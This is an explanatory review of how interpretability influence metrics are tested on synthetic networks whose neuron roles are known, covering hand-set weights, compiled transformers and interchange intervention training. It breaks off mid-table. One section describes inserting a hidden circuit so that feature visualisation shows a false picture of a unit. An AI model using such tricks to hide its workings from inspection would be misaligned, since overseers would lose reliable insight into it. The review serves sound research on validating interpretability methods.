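# Testing Feature-Influence Metrics on Neural Networks Whose Neuron Roles Are Known

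## What influence metrics claim and why they need a known answer

A neural network computes its answers using many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but the weights have no labels, and the people who trained the network usually cannot say what a given part of it does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. They often use influence metrics, which score how strongly some property of the input changes one small part of the network, or how strongly that part changes the output. They then use the scores to assign roles to parts, such as detecting French or recognising cars.

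It is hard to check whether a metric leads to the correct role for a neuron in an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows the true roles. One remedy is to run the metrics on synthetic networks, where a designer chose each neuron's role beforehand and any mistake is therefore easy to see.

### Neurons, features and two kinds of influence

The small part in question is usually a neuron, also called a unit: one hidden element of the network. It takes in several numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and computes a single number from them, its activation:

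a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each weight w sets how much one input counts, the bias b raises or lowers the total, and ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. Language models have thousands of such neurons in each layer. Many use a smoother function than ReLU, but the arithmetic is much the same.

A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "the text is in French". The field has no settled definition beyond that. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, treat features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature to be a structure in the network's activations that predicts a concept and causally influences it. This difficulty mostly disappears in a synthetic model, because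 the designer chooses the features and can list them.

A feature's influence on a neuron can depend on which other features are present. Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, x₁ = 1 for French text and x₂ = 1 for legal text, with weights 2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. Its activation is 1 for a French novel and 1.5 for a French contract, so "legal" adds 0.5 when the text is French. An English contract gives a total of −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, and an English novel also gives 0, so "legal" has no effect when the text is English. Both answers are right, so a metric has to report one or average over them, and the average depends on the proportion of French texts in the sample.

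Influence scores can measure two things that are easy to confuse. A feature-influence metric measures which features drive a neuron, while a neuron-attribution metric measures what the neuron changes in the output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a description of a component's role can cover what activates it or what follows from its activation, and should preferably cover both.

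A description of what activates a feature can fail to capture how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares ways of describing features in language models. The usual method, which looks at the inputs that activate a feature most, typically did better than two output-based methods at identifying what triggers the feature, but generally did worse at capturing its effect on the model's text.

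In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to identify "knowledge neurons", which they took to be where a language model stores facts. This metric adds up the output's sensitivity to a neuron as the neuron's activation rises from a baseline to its actual value. *Darkness Visible* (2026) replicated the method and found much the same neurons at the top for nearly all of 20 prompts, although the prompts asked for different facts. Setting the 20 top-ranked neurons to zero raised the probability of the target word by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should have lowered it. The scores may well have measured influence correctly, but people were wrong to infer from them that these neurons stored the facts.

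### Three roles, and superposition

The influence profile of a neuron is the list of its influence scores, one for each feature. Three shapes of profile matter here.

A monosemantic neuron has one feature that drives it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to a few distinct features. Bereska and Gavves repeat the standard example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. A diffuse neuron carries a small part of many features, none of which dominates. For example, a neuron in an email filter might become slightly more active for each of fifty properties, such as the message being long, being polite or mentioning a date.

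*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) tells these apart by dividing a neuron's activation to its strongest feature by the sum of its activations over all features. The blue neuron scores 1 or very nearly 1. A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars scores 0.5, and the email neuron, with fifty equal contributions, scores 0.02.

The diffuse role poses a particular problem because small contributions are hard to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) illustrates this on the output side. The experiment ranked neurons by their importance for reasoning separately on each half of a data set, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, barely better than chance, and 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. This does not prove that the neurons were diffuse in the sense used here, but it shows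 that a single-neuron score can be mostly noise while the group's score is stable.

Superposition is the leading explanation for neurons with mixed roles. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. For example, it can store three features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. If only feature one is present, projecting the stored arrow back onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the network recovers the input. If features one and two are present together, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each feature comes back at half strength. Superposition therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together, but it makes each of the two dimensions respond to more than one feature. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large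 language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can also become polysemantic without it, and researchers disagree about how polysemantic real neurons are.

### Why an ordinary trained network cannot settle the question

Influence metrics disagree a good deal, and comparing them with one another does not show which one to distrust. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods for scoring input features on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that practitioners treat as interchangeable (1 would mean identical rankings). The same paper points out that many of the methods compute different quantities, as with the 0 and the 0.5 for "legal" above, so much of the disagreement is to be expected.

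Agreement between methods does not help much either. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) treats true labels for neurons as impractical to create and uses voting instead. A method that ranks neurons for a concept scores well if other methods choose the same neurons. The best of the six methods tested shared more than 60% of their top neurons. Voting avoids a problem with the usual test, which trains a classifier on the chosen neurons and reports its accuracy. In one language model, such a classifier identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy using 100 randomly chosen neurons, against 95 to 98% using neurons that the methods had selected. But voting rewards whatever the methods have in common, including any bias they share.

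A neuron's proposed role can make sense to a reader without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. An experiment can easily separate the two by randomising the model's weights and checking whether plausible explanations still appear.

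*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few candidate features from a large dictionary. A language model described each candidate feature and then used the description to judge where in a text the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained models and for copies with random weights, particularly among the larger models. The descriptions may still have been accurate, since a random network can easily contain a feature that is active only at the word "blue", but a high score did not show that the model had learned the feature.

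*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects further cases of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. A random network has a known answer only in the sense that it has learned nothing. Testing on it can expose a metric that always produces an explanation, but cannot show that a metric finds the right role when one exists.

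Checking whether a method has found the right features requires knowing what they are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions and ran four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, only the 71% figure would have been available, and it would have looked like a fair success.

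*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron is active only for the first three. The paper scores four candidate descriptions of the neuron with three common metrics. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of images that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

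| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct description of a neuron is "pet", recall gives the same score to "animal", and precision gives the same score to "dog" or "cat". Only someone who already knows that "pet" is correct can recognize these ties as errors. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics by randomly deleting or adding concept labels and checking whether the score fell, and only five passed. These metrics evaluate verbal descriptions rather than influence, but testing influence metrics also requires a known answer.

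Even when the correct label depends only on features that the designer chose, a trained network can get every example right without using all of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network to 100% accuracy that ignored some of the features they had designed. High accuracy can also be misleading on ordinary data sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, and notes that test data often contain the same shortcut, so accuracy stays high and does not reveal the problem.

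In a starker case from speech research, *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites a finding that classifiers can detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent segments of one well-known set of recordings. In the paper's own tests on recordings of people with and without slurred speech, one classifier scored 0.90 on the silences and 0.82 on the full audio, where 1 is perfect. This second set has only 15 speakers, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a classifier that works on silence is clearly not relying on speech.

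### Known wiring, known reading, known effect

To call a network "known" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A network's wiring is its set of connections and weights. Researchers who have a network's files know its wiring, but they can learn little from the wiring alone. *FlyHack* (2026) uses a model of vision whose wiring has an independent source, the mapped connections of a fly's brain. Even so, the researchers had to replace connections one at a time to learn what each one did.

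The reading is the set of features that a neuron's activation depends on, along with how strongly it depends on each. "Depends" has to mean that changing the feature while holding the others fixed changes the activation. Correlation is not enough. Accented letters are common in French, so a neuron that depends only on accents will look like a French detector in most samples of text.

A neuron's effect is what happens to the output when someone changes the neuron. A neuron can have a clear reading and no effect. If the French neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, it still detects French, but nothing downstream depends on it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes, which are classifiers that look for a concept in a network's activations, can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The reverse problem is redundancy. Suppose two identical neurons each add 1 for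 French text, and the network answers "French" whenever the total is above 0.5. Removing both neurons destroys the ability, but removing either one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter in a test that removes neurons one at a time.

The labels monosemantic, polysemantic and diffuse describe what drives a neuron, so testing them requires a known reading. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron more strictly. They also require that interventions on its activation influence the behaviour connected with both concepts, so testing their label requires a known effect as well. By their definition, a disconnected neuron that responds to cats and cars would not count as polysemantic. Either usage is defensible, but a test's designer has to state which one the test follows, or the test will count a metric as wrong for measuring the other property. Claims about what a neuron does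 in the computation, such as "it stores this fact", require a known effect under either usage.

Researchers can inspect the wiring of an ordinary trained network, and they can measure the effect of changing any neuron by making the change, provided that they state what they replaced the activation with. But they have no agreed list of features to test their interpretation of a neuron against, whereas the designer of a synthetic network does.

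### The steps of a validation test

A test of an influence metric on a synthetic network has five steps.

1. Build the model. The designer lists the features and gives each neuron a planted role, for instance 20 neurons with one feature, 20 with three features and 20 with a little of everything.

2. Check the planted roles without using the metric under test. This means switching features on and off, alone and in combination, and recording each neuron's activation, then changing the neurons and recording the output. If the designer set the weights by hand, a calculation may be enough. If training produced them, the check is essential, since a network can reach the right outputs by another route.

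3. Run the metric blind. The person who runs it has the network and the inputs but not the list of roles, and chooses the settings before seeing any result.

4. Turn the scores into roles with a rule that was in place beforehand. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* calls a neuron monosemantic if its strongest feature accounts for more than 0.999 of its total activation, and admits that the exact threshold is arbitrary. It is worth applying the rule to the true influence profiles as well. If it gives wrong labels even there, the fault lies with the rule and not with the metric.

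5. Count the errors, separately for each role. If 90 of 100 neurons are monosemantic, a procedure that calls every neuron monosemantic is right 90% of the time and has found none of the others. A neuron with the correct label and the wrong feature is an error too. The count is also lopsided as evidence, as Zhang and colleagues make explicit for their own test: one clear failure refutes the claim that a method works on every network of a given class, while a pass leaves the claim open.

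## Networks with hand-set or compiled weights

A designer can know how a network works internally by setting its weights directly instead of training it. The designer can choose every weight by hand or write a program that a compiler translates into weights.

### Why designing the data is not enough

Zhang and colleagues made two images, one for each class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. A network trained on this pair classified both images correctly but ignored some of the designed features.

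They then made two versions of each image, one with only the centre object and one with only the edge object. The network still classified the edge versions perfectly, but its accuracy on the centre versions was 50%, which is chance with two classes. It had learned to use only the edge objects.

An attribution method that highlighted only the edge objects would have been right about this network, but it would have scored lower on a test based on the designed data because it missed the centre. The experiment used two training images, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

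### A colour counter built by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with four patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background. It must pick the colour with the most pixels.

The smallest building block checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

Gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

If x is greater than i, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1, so the result is 1. Otherwise both are zero. Subtracting one such block from another gives a detector for a single integer N:

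I_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x))

For N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0.

A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) combines three integer detectors:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I₂₅₅(r) + I₁₂₇(g) + I₀(b) − 2)

The result is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 if even one of them does not.

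The next layers count the pixels of each colour. In the simple version, all the weights are 1. On a 6 × 6 image, one layer adds up each 3 × 3 block and the next adds the four results. Trained networks hardly ever have such uniform weights, so a second version uses uneven ones. Several neurons cover the same block with different weights, and the next layer combines their outputs so that each pixel counts exactly once. With two pixels, for example, one neuron could have weights of 0.3 and 0.9 and another 0.7 and 0.1. A softmax function then turns the colour totals into probabilities.

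Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, the designers added redundant channels to the network, which are active at any pixel whose colour is neither a patch colour nor the background colour. Each one computes ReLU(1 − S), where S is the sum of the outputs of all the colour detectors, including one for the background. They feed into the counter through random weights. They are inactive on normal images, but they distort the counter's totals when an attribution method replaces a pixel with black, as many do by default.

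Two properties of the design make an answer key easy to write. Sensitivity means that adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and symmetry means that every such pixel changes it equally. The key therefore gives +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other colours and 0 to the background.

Symmetry holds exactly for the colour totals, but not for the probabilities. Suppose three colours have 12, 10 and 5 pixels. A softmax over these totals gives the leading colour a probability of 0.880. Removing one pixel of the second colour raises this to 0.952, while removing one pixel of the third colour raises it by less than 0.001, yet the key gives both pixels −1. The experimenters applied integrated gradients and another method, DeepSHAP, to the probabilities, so some of these methods' errors on the negative pixels may come from the key.

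### Which attribution methods failed

The test compares each method's scores a, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with the key g, pixel by pixel:

precision = Σ|a·g| / Σ|a|  recall = Σ|a·g| / Σ|g|

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the key for four pixels is 1, 1, 0, 0 and a method's scores are 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0, precision is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. In the main test, a method passes if its F1 reaches 0.5. The 2023 results depended heavily on the settings.

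| Method | How it scores pixels | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes the output's difference from a baseline back through the network | When the test ignores signs | On positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Scores whole regions of the image | With regions from the segmentation model SAM or from Quickshift | With regions from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up sensitivity between a baseline and the image | With the true background as baseline | With black as baseline |
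| Occlusion | Covers small areas and records the change in output | With the true background as cover | With black as cover |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Produce smooth maps of supporting areas | On positive pixels, with a smoothed key | Cannot show negative pixels |

DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, although it is partly meant to distinguish supporting pixels from opposing ones. LIME with Quickshift passed only narrowly, and failed when the threshold rose to 0.6. The baseline result is the most worrying for practice because the true background, (20, 20, 20), looks almost the same to a person as black, (0, 0, 0), and nobody knows the true baseline in an ordinary trained network.

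A second hand-built network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards over the inputs, had nearly perfect precision and recall on this network. IBA came last among the methods, ahead only of a constant map and random scores, even though it had the second-best F1 of eight methods for positive pixels in the colour task, where the network has a similar pixel counter.

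Zhang and colleagues also used their key to evaluate the tests that researchers use when they have no key. These tests change pixels, either in an order set by the attribution scores or at random, and check whether the output changes as expected from the scores. In the colour task, the rankings of methods from three such tests had correlations of 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 with the true ranking. The 0.02 was for insertion, a popular test, which therefore gave almost no information about which methods were right. Without the redundant channels' effect, the correlations were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. The two sets of correlations are not strictly comparable, because one used the key for positive pixels and the other used the key for all pixels.

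### Same answers, different wiring

Hand-set weights also let a designer build two networks that give the same answers in different ways. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) does this with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time. Both networks always decide correctly whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One network keeps seven running counts, while the other moves between a fixed set of states and has a neuron for each combination of state and latest letter.

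The test repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no such pair was left. The best possible strategy removes 42.7% of the string on average, and random removal takes 96.1%. Integrated gradients removed 47.5% on the counting network, which is nearly perfect, but 94.9% on the other, which is nearly random, although the two networks agree on every string. Occlusion removed 61.8% on the counting network and 52.6% on the other. In a further network, for matching brackets, the neurons were so close to their limits that small changes in the input had no effect, and all three gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of zero.

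### From input pixels to hidden neurons

All of these scores concern inputs. Testing scores for hidden neurons requires each neuron's influence profile as the answer key, instead of a map of relevant pixels. A designer who set the weights can calculate this profile, but the result depends on which features are listed. The orange detector is monosemantic if the features are colours, but it depends on three features at once if they are values of red, green and blue. A neuron in the pixel counter is monosemantic for colours and diffuse for individual pixels. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which also uses hand-built networks, points out that rotating the input axes by 45 degrees would swap its monosemantic and polysemantic examples.

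The scoring also has to change. Soft precision and recall make sense when all relevant pixels count equally, but for a neuron whose true influences are 1 and 0.2, the score should compare the whole estimated influence profile with the true one. The baseline also becomes an activation instead of a colour.

The designer would also have to add neurons that mix a few colours. Suppose one hidden neuron, h₁, counts orange and white pixels together, and another, h₂, counts only orange pixels. The network can use h₂ as the orange total and ReLU(h₁ − h₂) as the white total. With 3 orange and 5 white pixels, h₁ is 8, h₂ is 3 and the white total is 5. h₁ is polysemantic because it responds equally to both colours, but setting it to zero changes only the white total, which also becomes zero. A feature-influence metric should therefore report that both colours influence h₁, while a neuron-attribution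 metric should report that h₁ affects only the white total.

A designer who sets a network's weights by hand can calculate what drives any neuron and how that neuron affects the output, even on inputs that never occur in the data. But the network lacks anything that training would have produced. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully resemble a trained network, and they did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

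### Networks built to mislead a visualisation tool

Researchers can also insert hand-set weights into a trained network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this to test feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. People take the final image to show what the unit detects.

The experiment used Inception-V1, an image classifier whose last layer has one unit for each class. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, E, and trained it to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during visualisation. Three more units combine these signals. With k as a large constant, the wiring amounts to this:

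B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

Let k = 100. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. Then B = 0 and C = 8, so A = 8. During visualisation, E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D. The tool therefore produces a picture of a doughnut for A, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit for every unit in the last layer, which gave each unit another unit's picture. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.49% of the time. They also found a method that does not need E. In a layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, they added units with such a negative bias that photographs never activated them. Visualisation did activate them, because it pushes activations higher than photographs do. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not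 change.

The known answer here is only that A behaves like F on photographs. This shows that the picture is misleading, even without a full account of what F detects. But the rest of the network is as hard to understand as before, so the network cannot be used to test whether a metric finds the role of an arbitrary neuron.

The doughnut picture does activate A, but it is a mistake to assume that A responds to photographs in the same way. Black pixels cause the same kind of problem in the colour counter, and any influence metric that relies on unusual inputs or activations could mislead for a similar reason.

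These circuits were planted deliberately, so they do not show that visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared the activations from each class's visualisation with those from photographs of the same class, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. They also proved that knowing the images with the highest and lowest activation is generally not enough to predict whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

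### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting weights by hand is slow, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated it for transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in a text, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately. In the programming language RASP, from 2021, elementwise operations correspond to MLP layers, and a pair of operations called select and aggregate corresponds to attention.

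One of the example programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

| Line of the program | Part of the transformer | Result for x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | First MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Attention pattern of the second attention layer | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
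| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Values that the same layer averages | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or attention block from a library.
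4. It assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate. In the second attention layer, Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes the weights almost exactly equal on the selected positions and almost zero elsewhere. At the fourth letter, each of the four positions has a weight of 1/4, so the result is the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which is 1/2.

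Tracr's neurons are monosemantic because of steps 3 and 5. If a variable has a fixed set of values, such as letters, its MLP block works as a lookup table, with separate neurons for separate values. No other variable uses the same dimensions, so nothing else affects those neurons. For operations with two inputs, the block encodes every pair of values, so its neurons are monosemantic only if a pair counts as a single feature, which is debatable. The clean roles come from the compiler. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise attributes the readability of Tracr's weights in general to how they are made rather than to anything a model learned.

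Researchers can use a Tracr model to test whether a metric correctly identifies monosemantic neurons, but the model has few or no polysemantic or diffuse neurons. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream to make the models harder to read. This would hide the variables in the stream, but the neurons would stay monosemantic because a neuron's activation does not change if its incoming weights rotate along with the stream.

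They also compressed the residual stream to make the models more realistic. They trained a single matrix to squeeze the stream into fewer dimensions while matching the original model's output and the output of each layer. The model above shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss. A sorting model also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original had used a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to use one dimension for all of them. The compiler's labels were no longer a reliable guide to how the model worked, even though training could change only one matrix.

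### More programs, and what a failure means

A metric may work on two or three compiled programs by chance, so a good test needs more of them, but RASP is awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Language models wrote some of the programs and people wrote the rest. Writing RASP was still hard for language models in 2024, and GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 57 of 101 test programs with five attempts at each.

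Every program had to run, agree with a Python version on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile without errors, and the compiled transformer had to give the right output on the same inputs. These checks only test behaviour, so users still rely on the compiler for the roles of the components.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because the weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failing on compiled ones is evidence against the method. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious. They call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", but add that a method might fail because it depends on something that only real models have. This exception seems plausible for a method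 tuned to the statistics of trained networks. It seems less plausible for a metric that just switches a feature on and off and measures a neuron's activation, since that means the same thing in both kinds of network.

Compiled models also lack much of what is found in ordinary language models. Tracr's transformers have no layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in language models, and RASP cannot express computations that make one next word more probable and another less so. *ALTA* (2024), a later compiler, added loops but still starts from a human-readable program.

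The programs may be more realistic than the weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small trained transformers. They often found simple programs in models that could handle longer inputs than those in training.

Some newer benchmarks therefore keep the program but train new weights for it. InterpBench does this to get weights more like those of ordinary models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 such circuits and takes each component's role from the RASP source. But retrained transformers can fail to reproduce the program's behaviour, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) had to discard 21 of its 30 candidate programs for this reason.

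### Weights written by language models

A language model designed the newest hand-set networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed an earlier report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a working network in a single reply, without running any code. One of Astra's networks plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of those neurons track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where the ball will land.

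Astra described this design along with the weights, but the description had to be checked before it could serve as an answer key. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, and asked each model to translate them into Python. Neither model could run the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both assigned the neurons the same roles as the original description.

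Goworek and colleagues suggest that such networks could provide more varied test cases for interpretability methods, but say that their relevance to trained networks has yet to be established. Their weights differ from those of trained networks. In a network by Astra, the typical non-zero weight has a size of 10 and the largest reach 1,000. In a comparable trained network, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a typical size of 0.08 and none above 9. The large weights make neurons switch fully on or off, which may leave gradient-based metrics with little to measure, as in Hao's bracket network.

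The method also works much less well when the task does not reduce to a few rules. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks were right 49.6% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7%. Recognising a digit probably depends on many weak cues, so diffuse neurons should be useful for it. A designer who wants such neurons in a working network can choose a task based on a simple sum, like the uneven pixel counter, or use training but limit what it can change.

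## Networks trained to have a known structure

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights only to improve its outputs, so the network can compute those outputs in any way. A designer can restrict how it computes them by adding terms to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that depend on what happens inside the network. Gradient descent still sets every weight, so the resulting network resembles an ordinary one more than a compiled network does.

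### Swapping activations between two inputs

The extra terms use interchange interventions, also called resample ablations. These run a network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those it had on another input, the source.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the designer wants it to follow this program:

s = a + b

d = s + c

Suppose the base is 2, 3, 4 and the source is 10, 20, 30. In the program, s is 5 for the base and 30 for the source, so running the base with the source's s gives 30 + 4 = 34. Suppose also that one MLP is meant to hold s. The designer runs the network on the source, saves the MLP's activations and inserts them during a run on the base. If the output is 34, the MLP behaves like s, at least for this pair. If the MLP actually holds b + c, the output is 2 + 50 = 52. If it holds the whole sum, the output is 60, and if it does nothing, the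 output stays at 9. Ordinary outputs would not distinguish these networks, because they all add correctly.

### Interchange Intervention Training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, Interchange Intervention Training (IIT). The designer writes a program and assigns each of its variables to a group of neurons. The training procedure makes the same swap in the program and in the network, then adjusts the weights to bring the two outputs together. For a variable V and its assigned neurons N, the loss is a sum over pairs of a base b and a source s:

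Σ Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with N from s)

The network's weights affect both the base run and the source run, so the weights that feed into the swapped neurons get one update from each.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the program. The loss rarely reaches zero in practice, so they also report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer.

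They illustrate this with a tiny network for the logical operation AND, where 1 means true and 0 means false:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. It is correct on all four inputs, since the total is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. To match the program, however, h₁ should represent x₁ and h₂ should represent x₂. Swapping h₁ from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true) gives the program two true values, so it outputs "true", but the network's total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps produce such a mismatch, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

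After a single IIT update, all 32 swaps produce the correct answer, but h₁ still has a weight of 0.05 on x₂, so it is not strictly monosemantic. Interchange accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, so a small unwanted influence can remain if it never changes that answer. A feature-influence metric that reports a slight effect of x₂ on h₁ would be correct, even though the program has no such connection.

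The method also works on larger networks. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way got 99.1% of the training images right and none of the test images. When trained with IIT, the classifier got 93.9% of the test images right, with an interchange accuracy of 94.9%.

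However, a network could answer accurately without having the intended structure. In another task, a language model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Training on extra examples made its answers almost perfect but left its interchange accuracy very low.

### What the strict version adds

IIT swaps only neurons that have a role in the program. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rest of the network can therefore help compute the output. Its example is a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three parts, only one of which has a role.

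The IIT loss can be zero even when parts of the network with no assigned role affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x and then adds 2, while the network adds up three parts, A = 3x, B = x + 2 and C = −x. Part A has the role of 3x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping A gives 15 + 2 = 17 in both the program and the network, so the IIT loss is zero. But B and C also depend on the input, and swapping B alone gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9 instead of 5. An attribution metric that found B important would be right, but its result would count as an error under an answer key based on the program.

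Strict IIT therefore also swaps parts that have no role. Its loss has three terms:

| Term | What it compares | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
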